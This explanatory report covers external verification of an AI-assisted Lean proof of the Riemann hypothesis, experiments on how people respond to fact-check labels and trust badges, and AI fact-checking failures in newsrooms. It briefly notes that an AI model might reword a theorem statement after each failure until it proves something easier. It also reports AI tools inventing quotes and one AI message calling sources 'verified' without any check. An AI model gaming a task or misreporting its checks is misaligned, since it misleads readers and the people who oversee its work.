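| Is the proof valid? | Ran several independent kernels on the exported proof | Accepted |

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line of Lean: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this line to Mathlib. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof. A sceptic can read the line and the definitions behind it, and rely on the kernel to check the 17 million lines.

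Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions. Its formal statement came with the release, so outsiders had to read it more carefully. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out all five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the two hypotheses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that "generalised" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Some mathematicians use the term more broadly and, without that note, might think Alpöge had proved more.

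Sutherland also published the checks that ran into problems. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded these results as "declined", which is neither a pass nor a fail. A newer con-leche accepted the proof. Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. A higher limit gives a kernel more time without relaxing its rules, and the published logs show both runs, so this is less worrying than rerunning a check until it passes would normally be.

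Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. Sutherland posted the exported proof as a 7.7 GB download, along with the commands to check it. The newer con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory and took less than four minutes on 64 processor threads. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the code until Anthropic provided a machine that could compile it.

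Rubinstein repeated the Riemann checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with the same five statements. Six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's test the next day.

The ability to rerun the check matters more than Anthropic's own assurances. Alpöge works for Anthropic, whose model helped find the proof, and both had a lot to gain if the proof passed. But outsiders can run the kernels themselves, so they don't need to trust Anthropic's decision rule or an attestation from the company, and Anthropic could not have stopped them from finding out if the proof had been wrong.

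Repeated attempts do little harm here either. If a kernel accepted one wrong proof in a million, an AI model that submitted a thousand different wrong proofs would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one accepted. The weak point is the statement being proved, because a model that may reword it after each failure can end up proving something easier. Using a statement that other people wrote beforehand prevents this.

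A proof can pass the check without anyone understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of AI models, and the second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Mathematicians can already use the theorem in their own work, but it may be years before they can explain why it is true.

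## How readers respond to verification labels

A mathematician who doubts a Lean proof can run the kernel again, but people reading a news site usually can't rerun its fact-checker, so they have to decide how much to trust its labels. Researchers have studied such decisions in experiments, mostly online and mostly with headlines, social media posts or imaginary products. Verdicts on particular claims often change what people believe, even when the verdicts are wrong. General badges have much less consistent effects.

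### Right and wrong verdicts

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 or could click to see one. The preregistered main analysis measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones.

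People who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, but ChatGPT called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true. It called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. It did better on false headlines, recognising 18 of 20. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 per cent if "unsure" counts as wrong.

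The human fact-checks were all correct, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people prefer a human checker. The researchers also added that part of the study a year later, at reviewers' request.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with GPT-5.1 and live web search. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again. The chatbot had to begin its reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and it was right about 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the experiment and the type of headline.

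| Headline | AI verdict | ChatGPT 3.5: change in share of people believing it | GPT-5.1: change in trust (first experiment, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Not significant | +0.93, +1.09 |
| True | False | −13 points | −0.96, −1.02 |
| True | Unsure | Not significant | −0.63, +0.19 |
| False | False | Not significant | −0.78, −0.85 |
| False | True | Never happened | +0.45, +0.27 |
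| False | Unsure | +9 points | −0.49, −0.66 |

With the newer model, correct verdicts helped people a good deal, but a wrong "False" verdict lowered trust in a true headline at least as much as a correct one lowered trust in a false headline. The fifth row matters most for badges because it shows what happens when the chatbot calls a false headline true, which is like a badge given to unsound work. Trust in those headlines rose a quarter to a half as much as it did for true headlines correctly called true, so people seem to have kept some of their doubts. Everyone in these experiments used a chatbot between the two ratings, so some of the change may come from second thoughts or a wish to please the researchers.

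An "unsure" verdict had opposite effects on false headlines in the two studies. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that a story was possible but it had no information, which some readers may have taken as mild support. GPT-5.1 began with the word "Unverifiable". A publisher whose check returns no usable result should probably say so just as bluntly.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* (Bailey, 2025) describes it as especially strong when a system appears competent and people want to save time. These results fit that description, but they don't prove that people relied on the chatbots too much. Someone who knows nothing else about a headline is sensible to follow a checker that is usually right. It would be a problem if people followed a poor checker just as readily, but neither study tested this by varying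 the checker's accuracy.

People may not use a fact-check well even when it is available. When participants in the study by DeVerna and colleagues could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts, they looked at slightly more than half. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who looked at the verdict were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The verdicts may not have caused this difference, since participants may have clicked mainly on stories they already believed, but they evidently did not eliminate it.

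Warnings about the checker may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. A disclaimer under a badge could likewise change readers' stated opinion of the badge more than it changes their behavior.

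### AI and human checkers

Fact-checks can improve readers' discernment even when readers know that AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury tested this in three online experiments with 3,978 people, reported in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*. They presented fact-checks as the work of a person or as AI-assisted, which meant either that AI had written the whole check or that it had retrieved one written by a person. The checks presented as AI-assisted improved discernment even among people who had no positive view of AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI was involved.

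Shan, Thatcher and Wattal found a larger role for politics in a study forthcoming in MIS Quarterly. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes their two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw posts on subjects such as vaccines and immigration that had been checked by an AI, by a person or not at all. AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation. Differences between political groups are hard to measure precisely with only 370 people.

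He and colleagues gave their chatbots a political slant, with one relying on outlets such as the Guardian and the other on outlets such as Fox News. Participants mostly noticed the slant, yet their trust in headlines shifted by similar amounts whichever chatbot they used. When they could choose, 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Politics may have more effect on which checker people consult than on whether they accept its verdict.

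### The implied truth effect

A label on one story can also change how people see the stories around it. If a site puts warnings on some false stories, readers may assume that a story without a warning has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that this follows from Bayes' rule.

In a simplified version of their model, fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all stories, make no mistakes and put a warning on every false story they examine. A true story never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − *c*. The absence of a warning therefore multiplies the odds that a story is true by

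1 / (1 − c)

A reader who starts at even odds that a story is true, and believes that fact-checkers examine 75 per cent of stories, should give an unmarked story an 80 per cent chance of being true. If fact-checkers actually examine 10 per cent, the correct figure is 53 per cent. MIT News reports that David Rand, one of the paper's authors, considers the inference "actually perfectly rational", since readers can't tell an unchecked story from a verified one. The harm comes from overestimating how many stories fact-checkers examine.

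In the first experiment, 5,271 participants rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half of the participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The changes were small, but the gain for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the drop for labelled ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5 per cent thought that someone had checked and verified the headline.

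A second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content, put a bold "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Among people who saw the stamps, the figure was 16.1 per cent for stamped false headlines and 36.2 per cent for unstamped ones. Another group saw the same stamps plus "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. In that group, the implied truth effect disappeared and slightly reversed, with people less willing to share unmarked headlines than those who saw no stamps.

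That reversal suggests that once some articles carry a positive badge, readers may trust unbadged articles less, including accurate ones from a small publisher that has not bought the software. But the experiment used "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps together, so it can't show the effect of "TRUE" stamps alone.

Labels for AI-generated images have similar side effects. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar spillover from two experiments with 11,044 people. The labels also made people less likely to believe the accompanying post, even when it was true. This is a scope gap,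 since the label described the picture and people applied it to the claim. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found the reverse error among more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union, with false claims gaining credibility when they came with human-made images.

### Badges on verified accounts

Social networks have long used a badge to show that they have confirmed who owns an account. The badge does not cover what the owner posts, so it is a good way to test whether people confuse authenticity with credibility.

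*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that verification badges make tweets more credible. Each participant saw one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about soda fountains, and said whether it would change their behaviour. The first study, with 748 participants, found no effect, so the researchers ran another with 2,041. About 53 per cent said they would be more likely to act on a tweet with a badge, and 51 per cent said so of a tweet without one. Only 1.4 per cent mentioned the badge or its absence when explaining their answer, and just over half could later recall whether they had seen one.

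The badge multiplied the odds of a more favourable response by 1.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.31. At the top of that range, the 51 per cent would have risen to about 58 per cent. The study therefore rules out a large effect for unfamiliar accounts, but not a modest one.

A badge appears to matter more when people have to choose between two sources. In *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024) showed 1,600 Americans two contradictory posts, from either two accounts using the same police department's name or two doctors' accounts. The researchers randomly gave one account the badge. Of the participants, 43.9 per cent thought the verified account more likely to be right, 24.1 per cent favoured the other, and the rest saw no difference.

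This doesn't necessarily mean that people were confused, because if two accounts claim to be the same police department, knowing which one is genuine is good evidence about which bomb warning to believe. The study's most worrying result about badges is that the platform made no difference. By then anyone with a confirmed phone number could buy a badge on Twitter (now X), while Facebook still required government identification. Yet 43.8 per cent favoured the verified account on Twitter and 44.0 per cent on Facebook. Most participants knew that anyone could pay for Twitter's badge, but many still thought the company confirmed people's identities.

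Participants did respond to the rules for awarding badges when the researchers spelled them out. The odds of a more favourable judgment of the verified account were 1.3 times as high when badges required government identification, and 1.8 times as high when they were limited to well-known people and organisations. People can evidently use information about how a badge works, but they don't seem to look for it.

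### Seals and grades for AI products

Experiments on seals for AI products have had mixed results. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each group got a different adviser: an AI with no assurance, an AI certified by the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, an AI with a mathematical proof that it followed customers' preferences, or a certified human.

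| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding it (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI advisers. People felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one without assurance, although they had learned almost nothing about how it worked. Later news of a gain or loss affected their trust far more than the seal had. The descriptions also stated each seal's limits, for example that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly. Few real badges come with such disclosures, so the seals might have had more effect in an ordinary advertisement.

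*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally left trust unchanged, except among people who trusted the issuing organisation. Participants understood seals for formal verification the least and wanted them the most.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023), based on interviews and a Swiss survey, found that labels can increase trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes are high. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded label in traffic-light colours. In this preregistered experiment, 100 participants rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Higher grades clearly raised their trust, their intention to use a product and the price they thought it was worth. Grades are easier to compare than a seal that is either present or absent, which may explain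 these clear effects.

Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade, so a company with a poor result would do better to show no label. In the disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, people were likewise not suspicious enough when information was not disclosed.

People may also assume a seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that certified an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products.

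### The likely effect of a decorative badge

None of these experiments tested a decorative badge directly, but they allow a rough estimate of its effect. A bare "AI fact-checked" label is closer to the badge on a social media account than to a chatbot that gives arguments and answers questions. On a single article it will probably make little difference to most readers, and many won't notice it. The 0.27 to 0.45 points of trust that false headlines gained when they were mistakenly labeled "True" are better read as a high estimate of the badge's effect than as a typical one.

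The effect is likely to be larger among people who trust the organisation behind the badge, or who have to choose between two conflicting sources and know little about either. The 20-point lead for verified accounts gives some idea of the effect's size when people choose between such sources. Progressives may respond more than conservatives if the badge mentions AI, but the evidence is weak.

No participant in these studies learned what the publisher does when a check fails and then saw the same article with and without a badge, so it is unknown whether readers would value a binding check more than an advisory one, or would ask which kind they were seeing. The experiments also mostly measured first impressions, so they can't show how readers respond after a year of seeing the same badge every day, or after learning that a badged article was wrong.

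The experiments also leave out corporate buyers, insurers and regulators, who may matter more than ordinary readers. A purchasing department that requires a security certificate from every supplier will reject a company without one, whatever the department's staff think of the certificate. A decorative badge could therefore be very valuable to a supplier even if it persuades nobody.

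## AI fact-checks in journalism

A newsroom's options after a failed check depend mostly on when the verdict arrives and who receives it. A reporter who runs a draft through an AI fact-checker can correct a mistake before anyone else sees it, and an editor who gets the verdict an hour before publication can still hold the story. After publication, the newsroom can only correct or remove it. Newsrooms seldom publish a record of these decisions, so outsiders usually learn that an outlet went ahead despite a bad result only if someone leaks it, as happened at the Washington Post in December 2025.

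### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

On 10 December 2025 The Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast in its mobile app. The software picks about four news stories to suit each listener, and two AI hosts discuss each story in under two minutes. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reports that the feature took about six months to build. The product team created a scoring algorithm to rate episodes on factual accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging they were.

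Bailey Kattleman, the Washington Post's head of product and design, told NPR that one language model turns an article into a short podcast script, a second vets the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the final version. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports that a note in the app told listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its source material.

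Washington Post staff found mistakes in the newspaper's AI-generated podcasts within 48 hours of their release. Four staff members described the errors to Tani for *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). Some were mispronunciations, but the podcasts also misattributed or invented quotes and presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position.

Three days later, Tani (2025) published the results of the Post's internal tests in *'Iterate through'*. Before the release, testers had rated scripts as pass or fail, and the newsroom used the categories "publishable" and "not publishable". In three rounds of testing, between 68 and 84 per cent of scripts failed. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's prompts were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product review team recommended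 releasing the podcast anyway. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors.

| Check | Who ran it | When | What followed a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring algorithm | Product team | During development | Not stated |
| Pass/fail test | Testers, including the newsroom | Three rounds before release | Release with a warning label |
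| Second AI model | Software | On every script | Not stated |
| "Verify information" | The listener | After hearing the episode | The listener has already heard the error |

The failure rate overstates how many scripts had serious errors. Testers failed a script whenever they were in doubt, because the Post wanted the longest possible list of problems to examine. But even if half of the fails were precautionary, testers would have been sure of a problem in 34 to 42 per cent of scripts. Suppose each script covered one story and problems struck stories independently. At the lower rate, the chance that an episode of four stories contained at least one definite problem would be

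1 − 0.66⁴ = 0.81

or about four episodes in five. Some of those problems would be trivial, and the second AI model may have removed others if the testers saw the scripts before it did. The mistakes that staff heard after the release had presumably got past that model too.

People did the testing that produced the unfavourable verdict. Their check was advisory, because the product review team received the verdict and was still free to recommend release. It wasn't decorative, because the Post did not advertise it and it led to a warning label and a list of faults to fix. The second AI model is harder to classify. Kattleman told the public that it vets every script but did not explain what happens when it rejects one. The check is binding if the system then drops or rewrites the story, but advisory at best if the system only records the objection. One staff member asked in an internal channel,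 "What are the guardrails to ensure accuracy in this podcast?", according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Staffers Decry New AI Podcast Push*.

Editors were unhappy with how little say they had. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wrote that a serious newspaper would withdraw the tool immediately. The staff union pointed out to Chappell that the Post corrects errors in its stories, and asked why it should support technology held to a lower standard. Errors are also harder to correct in a personalised product. A correction on an article reaches everyone who reads it later, but an episode may have had only one listener, who would have to notice the mistake before anyone could fix it. A listener who followed the advice to verify would have to open four articles, which defeats much of the purpose of an eight-minute podcast.

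The Post defended the release as ordinary product development. A spokesperson told Tani that digital products go through design, prototyping and a beta stage, and that the Post launches them only if they prove successful for customers. The spokesperson named no pass rate that the podcast had to reach. Kattleman told Digiday that the Post would track how often people returned and how much they engaged. Those measures don't test accuracy, since a listener who doesn't notice an invented quote may well return.

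Before the release, Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, told the podcast The Rebooting that the cultures of technology and media clash over mistakes. Khosla, who could see both sides, said that in technology "getting something slightly wrong is not the end of the world", while people in media often treat it as if it were.

The Post's decision to release the podcast can be reasonably defended. Its test was deliberately harsh, so requiring most scripts to pass would have set a very high bar. Real use also turns up faults that a small group of testers would miss. Yahoo released almost the same product that week, and Tani considered it forward-thinking of the Post to try several products and see which ones worked. The Post also warned listeners truthfully, in the label, that the podcast could be wrong. The scale of the release is harder to defend. A beta normally limits the damage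 by limiting the audience, but the Post opened this one to registered users of its app and planned to promote it with notifications and onboarding screens. Its reviewers had also just concluded that small changes to the prompts probably wouldn't fix the podcast.

TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the Post kept the podcast running after the test results came out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (May 2026) still described the Post as experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. The podcasts may have improved a great deal by then, but a fourth round of the same test would be better evidence of improvement than the number of returning listeners.

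### Publishers that advertise their checks

The Post offered its podcast as a convenience and mentioned the second model mainly when reporters asked about accuracy. For some other publishers, the claim that they have checked something is a large part of what they offer.

In September 2026 the news site Futurism investigated Brown Brothers Media, which owns Space Daily and several other sites. One Space Daily article from April opened with what was evidently an AI model's message to its user: "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The message then gave a plan to write the article with four or five links to "real, verified URLs". Tobitt (2026) includes the case in *AI in journalism*, a running list of newsroom mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette.

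Nobody intended readers to see that sentence, so it was not a badge, but it shows how little "verified" can mean. A language model can write the word without having checked anything, and a working link proves only that a page exists, not that the page supports the article. Anyone who read the first line would surely have deleted it, so very likely nobody read the article before publication.

The company admitted that until May 2026 its sites had used bylines that did not identify real people. It told Futurism that human editors are now responsible for reviewing and approving every article. The April article predates that promise, so it is not evidence of whether the company is keeping it. However, Futurism found that the sites still appeared to publish fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, now under names such as "Space Daily Editorial Team".

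Similar leftovers have reached readers of better-known titles. Tobitt lists an AI model's comment on its own wording in Marie Claire Australia, an apparent editing suggestion in the Telegraph, and an offer of alternative headlines at the end of a Facebook post by Bristol Live. Spotting such remarks takes no research, so an editor who misses one when reading the final copy would probably also miss a wrong date.

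In late 2025, Factually, a website that answers users' questions with AI-written fact-checks, published two pages about whether immigration agents had shot a pastor with pepper balls in Chicago. Factually called the claim unsupported on one page and said on the other that it had found no credible reporting that identified such a pastor. In fact, a federal agent had shot a pastor in the head with a pepper ball, and news outlets had covered it widely. Fox News had run a story about video of the shooting on 8 October.

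The site's software turned a user's question into as many as three web searches and passed the top nine results to language models to write up. Both pages carried a note saying they relied on the materials provided. The note was accurate but did little to excuse the errors, because the software had chosen the materials. A search that finds nothing relevant is inconclusive, but under the heading "Fact check" it looked like a finding that the event never happened. In the experiments on headlines, people lost trust in true stories when a chatbot wrongly called them false, so such errors can harm accurate reporting.

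MHProNews, a trade publisher that covers manufactured housing in the United States, has outside chatbots check drafts of its articles before publication and later compare the published versions with the drafts. In one document, it asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether any other publication in its field does this. Grok found none and wrote that the process "prioritizes transparency, accuracy, and reduced misinformation". The publisher printed its question in full, and the question told Grok that people have called the process "rigorous".

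Publishing the question is more open than adding only a badge. Grok's answer covers how unusual the practice is and who might benefit from it, but not how many errors the chatbots found in drafts or what the publisher did about them. Grok's searches mostly returned the publisher's own pages and related posts. Readers would learn far more from the drafts, the chatbots' objections and the resulting edits than from a chatbot's opinion of the method.

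### Policies that promise a human check

Larger newsrooms usually promise that a person will check whatever AI produces. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an early Oxford Internet Institute study of AI policies at 52 newsrooms in twelve countries found "a surprising degree of uniformity". The Wall Street Journal tells readers that a journalist reviews any work with AI inputs before publication. Cleveland.com has an "Express Desk" byline for content produced with help from AI tools, and says that staff review and edit it.

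Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, studied how much AI-written text American newspapers publish and whether they tell readers. They collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones.

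The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Seven of the articles disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed it and 2 had one that banned it. At the two newspapers with bans, either someone used AI despite the ban or the detector flagged the article by mistake.

One of the policies required staff to verify AI-generated content for accuracy before using it, but readers can't see whether anyone did. Russell and colleagues reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. At least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quote or a wrong statistic, appeared in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated, compared with 5 of those labelled human-written. Any review these articles received before publication failed to remove those errors. AI may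 not be responsible for the whole difference, because smaller newspapers use it more and probably have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind.

These findings all depend on Pangram, a detector whose makers co-wrote the paper. The evidence for its accuracy is fairly strong. Pangram flagged only five (0.1 per cent) of 5,029 opinion articles that newspapers published before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, only about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. However, GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on only 392 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. If GPTZero was right every time they disagreed, about a fifth of the flags would be wrong. Even then, seven disclosures among roughly 157 genuine cases would be a disclosure rate of less than 5 per cent.

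Russell and colleagues traced the work of ten reporters who each had several flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT and 40 per cent of those from 2025. None of the ten told readers about using AI. The researchers emailed those with public addresses and received no replies. They recommend that newspapers collect a statement about AI use with every outside contribution and that reporters keep a log of their own use. A log would at least give an editor something to inspect, though a reporter who wants to hide AI use could leave entries out.

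A byline can be wrong, even though readers may take it as assurance that the named person stands behind the article. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at the Plain Dealer, found her name on a Cleveland.com story that she had neither written nor reviewed. It had appeared while she was on her honeymoon. Tobitt reports that the site called this an error and moved the story to the Express Desk byline. Another member of staff may well have reviewed the story, but the original byline gave readers the wrong name.

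Breaking the rules does have consequences at many newsrooms, usually after publication:

- The Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist in May 2026 over an article with quotes and sources that AI had made up. Its editor-in-chief cited two rules, that AI may not write articles and that a journalist must process whatever AI returns, and neither had stopped the article.
- The New York Times found that a quote it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views. Its note acknowledged that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned". The correction came more than two weeks after the article.
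- The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor who had used ChatGPT, after an AI professor complained on LinkedIn. Its editor conceded that Crikey had never sent the contributor its guidelines.

Penalties like these may make the next writer more careful, but they don't protect the people who read the first version. In the Crikey case, the site might never have noticed the problem without an outside complaint.

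One editor on Tobitt's list, Kevin Edwards of the Mississippi Free Press, did stop articles before publication. In April 2026 Edwards published a column by an author who turned out not to exist. Edwards became suspicious when the invoice arrived under a different name, then found that the author's social media links were dead and the headshot was AI-generated. Edwards then checked other new contributors and pulled three columns planned for publication. Edwards considered AI detectors unreliable and did not use one. The checks were simple, but Edwards also had the authority to refuse publication.

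A list of scandals leaves out the AI-assisted articles that editors reviewed properly. Tani reports that by December 2025 Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories, supervised by human editors, and that one had needed a minor correction. With so few stories, an editor can read every word.

### How accurate AI fact-checkers are

Human review is expensive, so newsrooms have good reason to want software that can take over more of the work. A better fact-checker wouldn't have changed the Post's decision, since the testers had already found the faults. But it could help a small newspaper with one editor, if the editor knows how far to trust it.

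Many earlier systems were tested on old claims, for which plenty of evidence was already online. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system built for newer claims. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to judge whether each source supports it, and combines those judgments into a verdict. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved the overall score by 5.9 per cent, restricting it to relevant documents by 14.7 per cent, and doing both by 19.1 per cent. Factually's pages on the pastor also went wrong in the choice of sources.

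On standard benchmarks RealTiCheck achieved a macro-F1 of 0.81. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the system's "supported" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of supported claims that it recognises:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict. Someone looking at a badge needs the precision on "supported" verdicts, which is the pass reliability, or the share of passes that are correct. An F1 score doesn't reveal this, since a score of 0.83 could come from a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.74, or the other way round. In the first case 5 per cent of passes are wrong, and in the second 26 per cent are.

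The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with the system's. The results depended on the threshold, the share of the evidence that had to support a claim before RealTiCheck called it supported. Its precision was 0.88 at a threshold of 75 per cent, but a threshold of 25 per cent balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest that users choose a threshold to suit the situation, for example to avoid false positives in routine work or to miss as little as possible during a major event. That makes sense for a professional who knows the threshold, but two publishers could use the same software at different thresholds and their badges would look identical.

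A precision of 0.88 is useful for a single claim but doesn't go far in a whole article. The hospital story from the beginning had 20 factual statements. If all 20 passed, each pass was 88 per cent reliable and the errors were independent, the chance that the whole article was right would be

0.88²⁰ = 0.08

or 8 per cent. This is too pessimistic for most newsrooms, because the study used possible misinformation, while a competent reporter's statements are mostly right before anyone checks them. If each pass were 99 per cent reliable, the figure would be 82 per cent. So even a very good checker would leave errors in nearly one in five such articles that carried its badge.

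The professionals' verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because the professionals had only the evidence available that day and sometimes disagreed. On claims where they were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 rose to 0.87, which suggests that some of its apparent mistakes were on claims that were hard for anyone to judge.

Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, is much more enthusiastic. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes how he left an AI agent to check 82 photos from X overnight in November 2026. One supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent found an interview that dated their first meeting to around 2009. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June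 2005. It concluded that someone had fabricated the scene, although it could not read the watermark that would have identified the image as AI-generated.

Another photo showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 picture from a film set, in which Cena wore a T-shirt and a checked skirt. It matched the paper in his hand, a white car and the pattern on the wall. Caulfield considers many of the 82 checks brilliant and expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process.

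These examples are impressive, and the agent's reasoning is easy to follow because it links to its evidence. But Caulfield built, tuned and evaluated the tool, and gives no error rate. Andrew Deck, who covers AI for Harvard's Nieman Lab, is more cautious about the technology in news generally. Deck told Chappell that generative models hallucinate and often sound confident when they are wrong.

The output "requires human validation", in Caulfield's words, but still saves hours. That is a good use of an advisory check, as long as the reviewer has time to disagree with it. If an agent got 95 per cent of its verdicts right, a batch of 82 would contain about four unmarked mistakes, and the reviewer would have to examine every check to find them. A newsroom that ran the agent every night but gave the reviewer only half an hour in the morning would be publishing most of the verdicts unchecked.

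## Scores and verified badges on model cards

People choosing an AI model often start with the test scores on its page, but a score alone doesn't show who ran the test or how. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, a score may come from the developer, an outside tester or a stranger who copied it from a paper. Some scores there carry a "verified" badge, but a second website, Evaluation Cards, uses "verified" to mean something different.

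### How a score reaches a model page

Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced the current system in February. Each model's folder can hold small files of test results, which the site copies onto the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. According to the site's documentation, *Evaluation Results*, an entry needs only a benchmark, a task and a score, so "GPQA Diamond, 0.412" would be complete.

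| Question about a score | Answer on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | Anyone; a link to the source is optional |
| With what settings? | An optional note, such as "no-tools" |
| Who sent in the number? | The developer, or anyone else who proposes a change to the model's files |
| Who may hide it? | The developer; the benchmark's maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard |

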